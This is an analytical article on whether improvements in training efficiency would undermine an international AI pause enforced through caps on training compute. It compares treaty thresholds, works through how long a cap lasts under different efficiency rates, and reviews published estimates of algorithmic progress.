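# Whether better algorithms would quickly defeat a pause on AI development that limits computing power

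## What a compute-based pause limits

A compute-based pause is a halt to advances in artificial intelligence that governments enforce mainly by limiting the computation used to train any one model. Researchers and campaigners have drafted several such international agreements since 2023, mostly because they fear that companies will build systems beyond human control before anyone knows how to make such systems safe. One serious technical objection is that computation is only one of the inputs that make a model capable, and researchers keep finding methods that need less of it, so a limit that looks strict in its first year may be loose by its fifth. Whether the limit would delay more capable models by decades or only by a year or two depends on how fast those methods improve, and on whether the pause itself would slow that improvement.

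### Compute, training and inference

"Compute" means the computation used to train or run an AI model. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. Large training runs take so many of these steps that researchers usually write the totals using powers of ten. For example, 10^24 FLOP is a one followed by 24 zeros.

Most current AI systems are neural networks, mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. A developer first pre-trains the network. For a language model, this means having it predict what comes next in a stretch of text, measuring the error, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce it, then repeating this across an enormous body of text. Further training, called post-training, turns this text predictor into an assistant or a programming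 tool. It often uses reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Running the finished model is called inference. A single answer takes very little computing power compared with training, but a company may run many copies of the model at once. Newer models also gain ability by working through a problem at length before they answer, which shifts some of the demand for computing power from training to inference.

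The compute in a training run depends on the number of weights, the amount of data and how many times the network goes through that data. A developer with more compute can therefore train a larger network on more text, and in practice this has made models better. The relation is regular enough that researchers speak of "scaling laws", and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes general performance as improving predictably with more compute. Developers have acted on this by increasing the compute behind top models about 1.5 billion times in fourteen years, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025).

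Scaling laws are patterns in past results, though, and no theory guarantees that they will continue. They are also much better for forecasting an average than any particular skill. The usual average is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, where lower is better. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures, which on a logarithmic scale were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) reported that abilities with a large impact on cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8. It would be hard to predict those particular abilities from the fall from 0.91 to 0.8 alone.

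### Why pause proposals limit compute

This unpredictability is a large part of the case for regulating compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, write that they would prefer to limit training according to what the resulting model can do, but that nobody can confidently predict this before training. Compute is a proxy that regulators can check in advance. Testing the model afterwards would be too late to prevent a dangerous one from being created, and governments would then have to control its use as well as the training of new models. The tests are also weak. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, note that small changes in a test's wording can change a model's score considerably, and that Britain's AI Security Institute does not consider its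 own evaluations able to certify a system as safe.

The rest of the case is practical. Data, algorithms and trained models are information, so anyone who has them can copy them at almost no cost. Chips are objects. Sastry and colleagues list four properties that follow from this or go with it:

- Large-scale training often needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power, which makes it detectable.
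- An owner or a government can physically keep others away from chips.
- Inspectors can measure and verify computing power.
- A small number of firms dominate several key steps of the supply chain, including chip design, fabrication, and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography that prints the finest circuits.

The chips are expensive too. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen Nvidia H100s, a standard data-centre chip, cost about $500,000 in 2025. They also think intelligence services could probably find data centres as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents (AI chips with the combined computing capacity of 10,000 H100s).

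Compute is still not a good measure of danger. Some specialised systems do impressive things with little compute. Sastry and colleagues, who favour compute governance, list algorithmic and hardware progress first among the problems with its feasibility and efficacy.

### Limits on a run, on chips and on research

"Limiting compute" can mean at least three different rules, and an argument that works against one of them may leave another untouched.

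A training cap is a legal limit on the total FLOP used to train one model. By itself, it restricts the size of each run but not the number of runs a developer carries out.

A limit on chips restricts how much computing hardware an actor holds, and is naturally measured in FLOP per second, which the literature confusingly abbreviates as FLOPS. Al Ramiah and colleagues give 10^20 FLOPS for a cluster and 10^25 FLOP for a training run as examples of figures in regulatory proposals. A cluster at that speed would reach the training figure in 100,000 seconds, a little over a day. A much smaller cluster could exceed the same training cap by running for months. A giant cluster could stay under it indefinitely if each run stopped early. This is why Scher and colleagues combine a training cap with a rule that any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents must sit in a monitored facility.

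A limit on research compute covers all the compute a company uses to develop better models, including the many small experiments through which its staff discover better algorithms. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes such limits. As a stopgap, the US government could require companies to use all their compute for inference. A more durable rule would require each company to devote, for example, at least 70% of its compute to inference for outside users and 25% to safety work. Companies would publish the code and results of their safety work so that auditors need not judge what counts as safety. If those two shares do not overlap, at most 5% remains for all other research and training.

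In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. He acknowledged in the notes to his essay that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up for some of the delay, though by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A training cap on its own would have much the same effect on a whole industry, delaying large training runs while the search for better methods continued.

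### The thresholds of one draft agreement

The most detailed of these drafts comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would prevent the development of superintelligence, by which they mean, in practice, any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to report the run beforehand, disclose all its code and data, and wait for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission.

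For models that already exist when the agreement takes effect, a separate rule bans further training above 10^23 FLOP. The draft counts all such training as post-training, whatever its method. Developers have already released the weights of many large models, so a treaty could not stop people from running them, but it could try to limit how much people improve them. The coalition's technical body could authorise exceptions, some above the cap, for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

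The table compares these thresholds with three existing models and some thresholds from other laws and proposals. The last column is a calculation that assumes 100,000 H100s, each running at half its rated speed of 989 trillion operations per second.

| Training compute (FLOP) | What it marks | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Lowest threshold among the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues compare | 20 seconds |
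| 10^22 | Monitoring begins in the MIRI draft | 3 minutes |
| 10^23 | Cap on post-training of older models in the MIRI draft | 34 minutes |
| 10^24 | Cap on new training in the MIRI draft | 5.6 hours |
| 3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3 | 17 hours |
| 4 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-R1 | 22 hours |
| 5 × 10^24 | gpt-oss-120B | 28 hours |
| 10^25 | "Systemic risk" category in the EU AI Act | 2.3 days |
| 10^26 | Reporting duty in the Biden administration's former executive order | 23 days |

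The cap of 10^24 lies below all three models, which Scher and colleagues describe as near the frontier as of 2025. By their count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that level by the middle of 2025. For the strongest closed models the comparison is harder, because public data are lacking and confident estimates exist only for some. The last column gives a rough idea of the distance all the same. The largest data centres already hold more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, and one of that size could finish a run a hundred times larger than the cap in under a month. It could also finish about four runs a day at exactly the cap, which is the difference between limiting runs and limiting research in its plainest form. (The MIRI draft does not leave that gap open, since it requires approval for those runs and restricts algorithmic research as well.)

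Nobody knows how much compute it would take to reach the danger level, the capability that a pause exists to prevent. Scher and colleagues therefore set their limit below the point at which they expect models built with 2025 algorithms to be dangerous, partly to leave a buffer for better algorithms. In the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, regulation starts at anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range, though the rules above that threshold also differ between proposals.

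### A fixed cap and an improving input

Algorithmic progress means improvements in methods and data that yield the same capability from less compute, or more capability from the same compute. For example, a developer might find a network design that learns more from each example, or remove repetitive and badly written text that was wasting part of the training run.

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the MIRI cap, so nobody could train it from scratch under that agreement. Suppose that a year later better methods have cut the requirement to a third, which is the average yearly gain that Scher and colleagues take from earlier research. Even with the same cap and the same number of chips, a developer could then train an equally capable model with 10^24 FLOP and stay within the cap, subject to whatever approval the rules require.

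The efficiency rate is the factor by which the compute requirement falls each year, here 3x. For a developer who always trains at the limit, this means that a run of 10^24 FLOP one year into the pause is worth as much as a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP with the methods of the starting year. Researchers express this as effective compute, which is the actual training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. A training cap fixes actual compute but lets effective compute rise, so the question is how long the cap can keep capability below the danger level.

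### The pacing proposals of late 2026

Much of the policy debate in late 2026 was about "pacing the frontier", or slowing the most advanced AI development without necessarily stopping it. Many of the proposals do not rely on a cap on training compute. Amodei has rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Rather than cap computing power, he would have regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He also wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successors. On the same day, 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human intelligence, according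 to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest that if pacing becomes necessary, governments should set thresholds for the automation of AI research and encourage companies that cross one to move resources away from the riskiest work. In Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI.

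Pachocki's proposal is the most similar to a training cap, since it also relies on a single technical number. He wants developers to agree on limits defined partly by perplexity, and not to cross them until monitoring of AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. Better pre-training methods would not evade such a limit the way they evade a FLOP limit, because they lower perplexity just as extra compute does. But step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, and laboratories measure perplexity on different data. Pachocki concedes both points, Infobae reported, and he has not said what the first limit should be.

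Training caps remain mainly in the treaty drafts, where the parties would be governments that do not trust each other. The number of operations used in training is a rough guide to danger, but inspectors from both sides can check it.

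## How large the efficiency gains must be to defeat a fixed cap

A fixed cap on training compute stops working once a developer can reach the danger level without exceeding the cap. How soon that happens depends on how far the cap is initially set below the compute needed to reach that level, and on how quickly better methods reduce that requirement.

### How long a cap lasts

Let R be the FLOP that the danger level takes with the methods available on the first day of the pause, C the training cap, and g the efficiency rate. After one year the requirement has fallen to R/g, after two years to R/g^2, and after t years to R/g^t. The cap fails when the requirement has come down to C:

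R / g^t = C, which gives t = ln(R/C) / ln(g)

To defeat the cap, efficiency gains must be as large as the margin, R/C. If reaching the danger level takes 100 times as much compute as the cap allows, methods must become 100 times more efficient. The rate of improvement determines only when this happens. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which efficiency improves 3x a year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 in 2024. At that rate, a margin of 10 would be gone in about two years.

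The table gives the years until the cap fails.

| Efficiency rate | Margin of 10 | Margin of 100 | Margin of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 16x a year | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 60x a year | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

The rates come from published estimates, which range from 3x to 60x according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). The margins are assumptions, and nobody has measured one because nobody knows R.

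Under the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP, the three columns correspond to danger levels that take 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. Existing models give some idea of which is more plausible. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, the largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Someone who thinks Grok 4 is well short of the danger level might conclude that R is at least that large. The margin would then be at least 500, and the cap would last at least 5.7 years at 3x a year or 1.5 years at 60x.

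That conclusion is a bit too optimistic, because Grok 4 is a 2025 model and R refers to the methods available when the pause begins. If methods improve 3x in a year, a developer could then match Grok 4 with about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. The margin would shrink to 170, and the cap would last 4.7 years. In general, waiting a year to impose the same cap shortens its useful life by a year, because the date when 10^24 FLOP becomes enough depends on how fast methods improve, not on when governments sign.

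Uncertainty about R can matter as much as the efficiency rate, though most of the argument about whether a cap can work concerns the rate. In the table, raising the rate from 3x to 60x a year divides the life of the cap by 3.7, while cutting the margin from 1,000 to 10 divides it by 3. A hundredfold uncertainty is not unusually large for a number that nobody has been able to estimate confidently. At 3x a year, each factor of ten in R moves the date of failure by 2.1 years. R could also be smaller than C already, in which case the cap fails on its first day and slowing research would not help.

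The calculation is pessimistic for two reasons. First, it ignores the inspectors, who would still have to approve a dangerous run just under the MIRI cap. At 3x a year, it would take another 4.2 years for such a run to fit below the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP as well. Second, it uses rates that researchers have mostly measured as catch-up progress, on capabilities that some model already had. One way to catch up is distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI points out that this reduces the compute needed to match the larger model but does not help a developer get beyond it. If nobody has yet built a model at the danger level, developers have no such model to distil, and R may fall more slowly than the measured rates suggest.

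### Freezing training at today's largest run

The MIRI cap is hundreds of times smaller than the largest known run. A milder rule would let developers keep training at today's scale but not beyond it. The same formula applies, with C equal to today's largest run, but the margin is then only the gap between today's best models and the danger level, and that gap may be small.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. If efficiency improved by 3x a year over the same period, effective compute grew by 5 × 3 = 15x a year. A freeze removes the factor of 5 and leaves the factor of 3. Because these gains multiply, we compare their logarithms. ln(3)/ln(15) is about 0.41, so effective compute keeps growing at about 41% of its former speed.

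| Efficiency rate | Growth in effective compute before the freeze | Share of that growth left | Years to gain 100x without a freeze | Years to gain 100x with a freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 15x a year | 41% | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| 6x a year | 30x a year | 53% | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 16x a year | 80x a year | 63% | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 60x a year | 300x a year | 72% | 0.8 | 1.1 |

A freeze on computing power slows AI progress without stopping it, and the delay is shortest when algorithms improve fastest. For a danger level 100 times beyond today's largest training run, the freeze adds two and a half years if algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year, and about four months if it grows 60x a year.

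A cap set far below today's largest run works quite differently. Suppose that the danger level is very close, only three times beyond the largest run in effective compute, and that efficiency improves by 3x a year. Without any pause, developers would get there in about five months. A freeze would stretch this to a year. A cap 500 times lower would first force them to spend 5.7 years recovering the effective compute they already had, and they would reach the danger level after 6.7 years. In other words, a freeze multiplies whatever time was left, which is little help if not much was left, while a low cap adds a fixed number of years on top. (The older and larger models would of course still exist, and people could go on using them.)

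The 41% figure depends on how fast training compute would have grown without a freeze. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for that growth is 4x to 6x a year, which changes the share left by only about three percentage points in either direction. Growth may also slow without a freeze, which would change the share more. Part of the growth came from developers lengthening their training runs by about 1.4x a year, and Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense. On the current trend, developers will reach that limit around 2027. Growth would then drop from 5x a year to about 3.6x, unless they made up the difference with more chips. A freeze would then leave 46% of the pre-freeze growth instead of 41%, because there would be less growth for it to remove.

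### If research slows down too

The calculation so far assumes that efficiency improves as fast during a pause as it would without one. This is probably wrong, because researchers use a lot of compute to test new methods and because a pause would change what companies pay people to work on. If efficiency improves at a fraction s of its former speed, measured on a logarithmic scale, the yearly gain drops from g to g^s and the life of the cap increases from t to t/s.

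With a margin of 100 and efficiency gains of 3x a year, the cap lasts 4.2 years. At half speed, which means gains of 1.7x a year (the square root of 3), it lasts 8.4 years, and at quarter speed it lasts 16.8 years. If the rate before the slowdown was 16x a year, half speed means 4x a year, and the same cap lasts 3.3 years. Slowing from 16x to half speed would therefore still leave progress faster than the 3x a year that treaty drafters usually have in mind.

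There is a serious argument that s would be small. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use an economic model in which new ideas get harder to find and compute for experiments is the only input to finding them. In the long run, algorithmic progress is then proportional to the growth of experiment compute, so it halves if that growth halves and gradually dies away if that growth stops. They apply the model to an ordinary slowdown in spending rather than a cap. Using OpenAI's projections for its compute, they calculate that AI agents able to complete month-long software tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the past trend implies.

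On this view the freeze calculation is too pessimistic, because it treats growth in compute and growth in efficiency as separate when the first has been driving the second. But a training cap alone does not freeze experiment compute, since it leaves the number of small experiments unlimited. Whitfill and colleagues also call their assumption that compute is the only bottleneck contestable. It excludes the case in which AI systems do the research and speed it up, a concern raised in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. In that case s could be greater than 1. At twice the former speed, efficiency would grow 9x a year instead of 3x, and a cap with a margin of 100 would last only 2.1 years.

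The timing of a slowdown also matters. In the model that Whitfill and colleagues use, progress slows gradually after experiment compute stops growing. Researchers are at first as productive as before, but their gains become rarer over time. When the rate changes, the margin lasts until the product of the yearly gains reaches it. Suppose that the gains are 3x in the first year, 2.5x in the second, 2x in the third and 1.5x in every later year (these numbers are invented). A margin of 10 then lasts 2.4 years, compared with 2.1 at a constant 3x a year. A margin of 100 lasts 7.7 years instead of 4.2, so a gradual slowdown mostly helps governments that started with a large margin.

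### Steady gains, jumps and new paradigms

All of these calculations assume smooth progress, and the formula covers only what Scher and colleagues call the "fast grind" of steady gains. In explaining why they would restrict research as well as training, they distinguish these gains from sudden jumps and from entirely new ways of building AI.

Scher and colleagues argue that if progress held at exactly 3x a year, there would be plenty of signs that the agreement was becoming unstable. A government that knew the margin had shrunk to a factor of 9 would have two years to respond at that rate, or a little over six months at 60x a year. But no government would know that the margin was 9. It could measure the efficiency rate each year to see how fast the margin was shrinking, but it still wouldn't know how much remained. Barnett stresses that there are no clear "points of no return", and that people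 may learn where a threshold was only after passing it.

The best-studied jump is the transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all language models now use. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared 103 transformer models with 127 others, most of them built on older designs that read text one word at a time. Its median estimate was that an older design would need 7.2x as much training compute to match a transformer's accuracy in predicting text, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3x to 45.7x. At 3x a year, that gain equals 1.8 years of ordinary progress, with a range of 1.1 to 3.5 years across the interval.

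A single jump of that size early in a pause would nearly exhaust a margin of 10 but use up much less of a margin of 1,000. The average of 3x a year already includes the transformer, so adding a similar jump to that average would count it twice. Ho and colleagues put the total gain between 2014 and 2023 at around 22,000x. Dividing out the transformer's 7.2x leaves about 3,100x over nine years, or roughly 2.4x a year. The table uses that lower rate and compares a pause with no jump to one in which a transformer-sized jump arrives on the first day.

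| Margin | Smooth progress at 3x a year | 2.4x a year, no jump | 2.4x a year, with a 7.2x jump at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 years | 2.6 years | 0.4 years |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 5.2 years | 3.0 years |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 7.7 years | 5.5 years |

Jumps therefore make the forecast less reliable, though not much worse on average. The effect is greatest for a cap with a small margin, which could last anywhere from a few months to two and a half years.

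The size of a jump also depends on what is measured. Ho and colleagues warn that their method is poorly suited to measuring individual innovations, and they cite an earlier comparison in which a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 model on an English–French translation test with 61 times less compute. Some of that 61x must come from three years of ordinary progress. A more recent change in training produced step-by-step reasoning models. One estimate in Epoch AI's collection is that the early ones brought a gain of roughly 10x on tests of science and mathematics, enough to use up an entire margin of 10 for those skills.

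A jump would also be permanent and take effect quickly, since developers can use a better training algorithm in their next run. Barnett classes continued algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse, and failures in monitoring chips as at worst difficult to reverse. This seems right, because inspectors who can close a data centre still cannot make researchers forget a published method.

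New paradigms are harder to reason about because no rate or past average applies to them. Scher and colleagues think that approaches to AI other than deep learning (the training of large neural networks) would probably use far less compute, and they accept that their agreement would not be robust if one succeeded. In the formula, a new paradigm replaces R with another number, which may already be below the cap. Barnett calls this possibility more speculative and places reasoning models somewhere on a spectrum between ordinary progress and a real change of paradigm.

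Nobody can rule out such a discovery, but people have looked for one for a long time, which is the main reason not to worry about it. Epoch AI's newsletter makes a similar argument that methods that would greatly increase capability at the same training compute are probably hard to find, or researchers would have found them already. This is good evidence about the next year or two but much weaker evidence about the next twenty. If the chance of such a discovery were 2% a year (an illustration, since there is no way to estimate it), the risk would be 1% during a six-month pause, 4% during a two-year pause, and 33% during a twenty-year pause.

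### Pauses of six months, two years and twenty years

Whether better algorithms would defeat a cap "quickly" depends on how long the cap has to last. Rearranged, the formula gives g^t as the margin a cap needs to survive a pause of length t.

| Length of pause | Margin needed at 3x a year | At 16x a year | At 60x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.7 | 4 | 7.7 |
| Two years | 9 | 256 | 3,600 |
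| Twenty years | 3.5 billion | about 10^24 | about 4 × 10^35 |

Algorithmic progress is a minor problem for a six-month pause. A tenfold margin is enough at any of the three rates. Even a freeze at today's largest run limits six-month growth in effective compute to 1.7x at the lowest rate, compared with 3.9x without the freeze. Critics of a six-month pause need a different argument, such as that it achieves too little.

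Whether a cap could hold for two years depends heavily on which estimate of the rate of efficiency improvement is right. If efficiency improves by 3x a year, a margin of 10 is just enough, and a cap as low as the one in the MIRI draft would probably have a much larger margin. At 16x a year, the same pause needs a margin of 256, which that cap might or might not have. At 60x, it needs 3,600. Barnett writes that governments would probably need some restrictions on AI research to restrain progress for more than "a few months". That is a fair assessment of a freeze, or of any cap with a small margin when efficiency improves quickly. But it is too pessimistic for a cap hundreds of times below the danger level, since a margin of 500 lasts a year and a half even at 60x.

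A cap meant to hold for twenty years would have to be absurdly low if algorithmic efficiency kept improving by 3x or 16x a year. Suppose training a dangerous model now takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's training run. At 3x a year, the cap would have to be about 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP, which a single H100 running at half its rated speed can perform in five minutes. At 16x a year, it would have to be a few hundred arithmetic steps. Nobody will ever train a dangerous model with so few steps, so progress must slow from that rate well before the twenty years are up.

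Ho and colleagues urge caution even over much shorter periods. They did not directly observe a gain of 22,000x, or even 10,000x, in their data, and they found no compelling evidence that developers can train extremely small models to match much larger ones by applying every modern innovation. The table's last row is best read as a sign that a constant rate is the wrong assumption for a long pause, not as a forecast.

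For a cap with a margin of 1,000 to last twenty years, efficiency must improve by an average of no more than 1.41x a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is a little under a third as fast as 3x a year, an eighth as fast as 16x, and a twelfth as fast as 60x. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt that could last decades, do not expect a cap on training alone to slow progress that much.

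## How fast training efficiency has improved

Published estimates of how fast training efficiency improves range from 3x to 60x a year, partly because researchers are measuring different things. They cannot observe algorithmic progress directly, so they usually estimate how much of the improvement in AI models comes from extra training compute and attribute the rest to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth left over after accounting for labour and capital. Any error in the compute figures or capability scores therefore also ends up in the estimate of algorithmic progress.

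### Text prediction, 2012 to 2023

The figure of 3x comes from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. They collected 231 language models and their scores at predicting text from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, another long-established collection. Their starting point was an existing scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, N is the number of weights, and D is the amount of training data. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, and the other letters are fitted constants. Adding weights or data lowers the error, with diminishing returns.

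This law leaves no room for better methods. Ho and colleagues therefore assumed that each passing year has the same effect as enlarging the network and the dataset. A model with N weights in year Y then performs as if it had

N_eff = N × exp(a(Y − Y0))

weights, where Y0 is a reference year and a is the yearly growth rate. Data gets a similar formula with a rate of its own. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

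In the fit, effective compute doubled every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is growth of 2.7x a year (1.8x to 6.3x). Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation, and the ten that best predicted data held back from the fit gave a similar median but a much wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months. According to Epoch AI, a later calculation with updated data left the central estimate at 3x a year but widened the interval to between 1.5x and 64x, so even the most cited low estimate does not rule out very fast progress.

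Ho and colleagues also looked at whether the pace of progress had changed. Progress was clearly faster after the start of 2017 than before it, but the pace differed little before and after other cutoff dates, and they found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up.

The study cannot easily separate the effects of better methods from those of larger training runs, because developers adopted both at the same time. It also covers only pre-training, so it leaves out the reinforcement learning behind today's reasoning models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still relies on the study for algorithmic efficiency.

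### Benchmarks since 2023

Most people care less about how well a model predicts text than about whether it can write a program or solve a problem. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, test this more directly. But the best models often get close to full marks within a year or two, so few benchmarks are useful for long.

To get around this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They assumed that a model's expected score is

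score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because the models took overlapping sets of benchmarks, the fit can compare two models that never took the same one. It puts GPT-4 at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

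The next step relates capability to training compute F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

In this equation, k is how much capability increases with compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Models in the same family share a training recipe but use different amounts of compute, so differences in their capability should be due to compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives an efficiency gain of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6x, a year.

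The estimate depends almost entirely on k, which is calculated from only twelve models. A lower k means that compute explains less of the improvement and better methods explain more. The first two LLaMA families give rates of 5x and 4x a year, while LLaMA 3.1 gives 20x. Across the three, the confidence intervals run from 1x to 50x. The researchers were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

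Aaron Scher of MIRI took a simpler approach in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025. He chose several score levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level, he found the models that reached it with less training compute than any model before them and fitted a line through them. The slope of the line measures how fast the compute requirement fell.

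The median of Scher's slopes is 16x a year. A weighted average, using weights he chose, is 57x, which he rounds to 60x. But the rate is 2.1x at one level and about 30,000x at another. Leaving out the 30,000x level lowers the weighted average to about 25x, while the median stays at 16x. The median is therefore a much better summary of his data than the number in his title.

One critic in the comments suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had driven the result by making the early compute requirements look too high. Scher repeated the analysis without them and got 44x and 16x. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought the method was unreliable because the slopes were so scattered. Their predictions were similar, however. Scher predicted that matching the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp a year after its release would take a twentieth of the original compute,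 and the critic predicted about a thirteenth. Scher's overall estimate for catch-up progress is 20x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) later found much slower progress. It analysed the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on a broad benchmark called MMLU-Pro. It separated the effects of training compute, release period and developer, and attributed the remaining variation to individual models. It measured scores in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of correct to wrong answers. Ten times as much compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, while moving from the first release period to the last, with compute unchanged, raised them by 0.69. The improvement shared by all developers therefore had the same effect as multiplying training compute by 10^(0.69/0.79),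 or about 7.5.

The midpoints of those two periods are about 1.6 years apart, which gives a rough yearly rate of around 3.5x. The estimated gain by the middle period was already 0.70, so, taken literally, the results would mean that shared methods stopped improving in 2024. It seems more likely that the data are too noisy to show when the gain occurred.

### A comparison of two Qwen models

Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show how such a rate comes about. Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and did better on benchmarks. Scher calculated that training it took about a tenth as much compute, or roughly 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP. (The "A3B" means that only about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights are active at a time, which makes each step of training cheaper.)

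If the requirement falls tenfold in 7.5 months and keeps falling at that speed, the yearly rate is

10^(12/7.5) = 10^1.6, or about 40x.

Because the interval is so short, small errors in the compute estimate greatly change the annual rate. The rate would be 13x a year if the newer model needed a fifth of the compute, and about 120x if it needed a twentieth.

The newer model also reasons at length before answering. Although it is smaller, it produces so many more words that it costs more to run than the older one, which offsets part of the saving in training. The longer reasoning cannot fully explain that saving, because the two models were already very close in capability before post-training. The figure also excludes the compute used for any larger model whose outputs Alibaba may have used to train the newer one.

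A comparison over a longer period is less sensitive to such errors. Over five years, a twofold error in compute would change the yearly rate by only about 15%. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, with about as much compute as GPT-3, released in 2020, but the newer model does substantially better on a general-knowledge benchmark. Epoch AI used the scores of OpenAI's other non-reasoning models to estimate how much extra compute would have produced the same improvement, and found that training efficiency had improved by 2x to 5x a year.

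### Why the estimates differ

Anson Ho, first author on both the 2024 study and the Rosetta Stone paper, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026. His best guess is that training efficiency improves 10x a year, counting all training, including post-training. This is his judgement of existing studies, not a new measurement, and he says his guess might change from day to day.

| Source | Measure of capability | Yearly gain | Range |
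|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction | 2.7x | 1.8x to 6.3x (95% interval) |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro | about 3.5x, converted from 7.5x over 1.6 years | none given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 benchmarks on one scale | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Epoch AI review, 2026 | Judgement from several studies | 10x | 2x to 50x (80% interval) |
| Scher | Average of ten benchmarks | 16x (median) or 57x (weighted average) | 2x to 200x (80% interval, around his overall estimate of 20x) |

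The choice of test explains some of the disagreement. Developers tune their models for popular benchmarks, and benchmark questions end up in training data, so scores can rise faster than real ability. Newer benchmarks also favour newer models. For example, Scher's index includes tasks that require software tools, which almost nobody trained models to use in 2023. Even with the same method, the result depends on the subject tested. When Mertens and colleagues switched from MMLU-Pro to a set of difficult mathematics problems, the shared gain rose from 7.5x to 11x.

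Better training data accounts for another part, since all these estimates count it as algorithmic progress. Ho came to suspect that it matters more than better algorithms. At 10x a year, the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would imply a millionfold gain in efficiency, yet the two models' designs do not look different enough to explain that. Over the same years, developers replaced messy web text with carefully filtered and often machine-written material, and began to spend billions of dollars on data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives experimental evidence for Ho's other explanation, that some methods save more compute in larger training runs.

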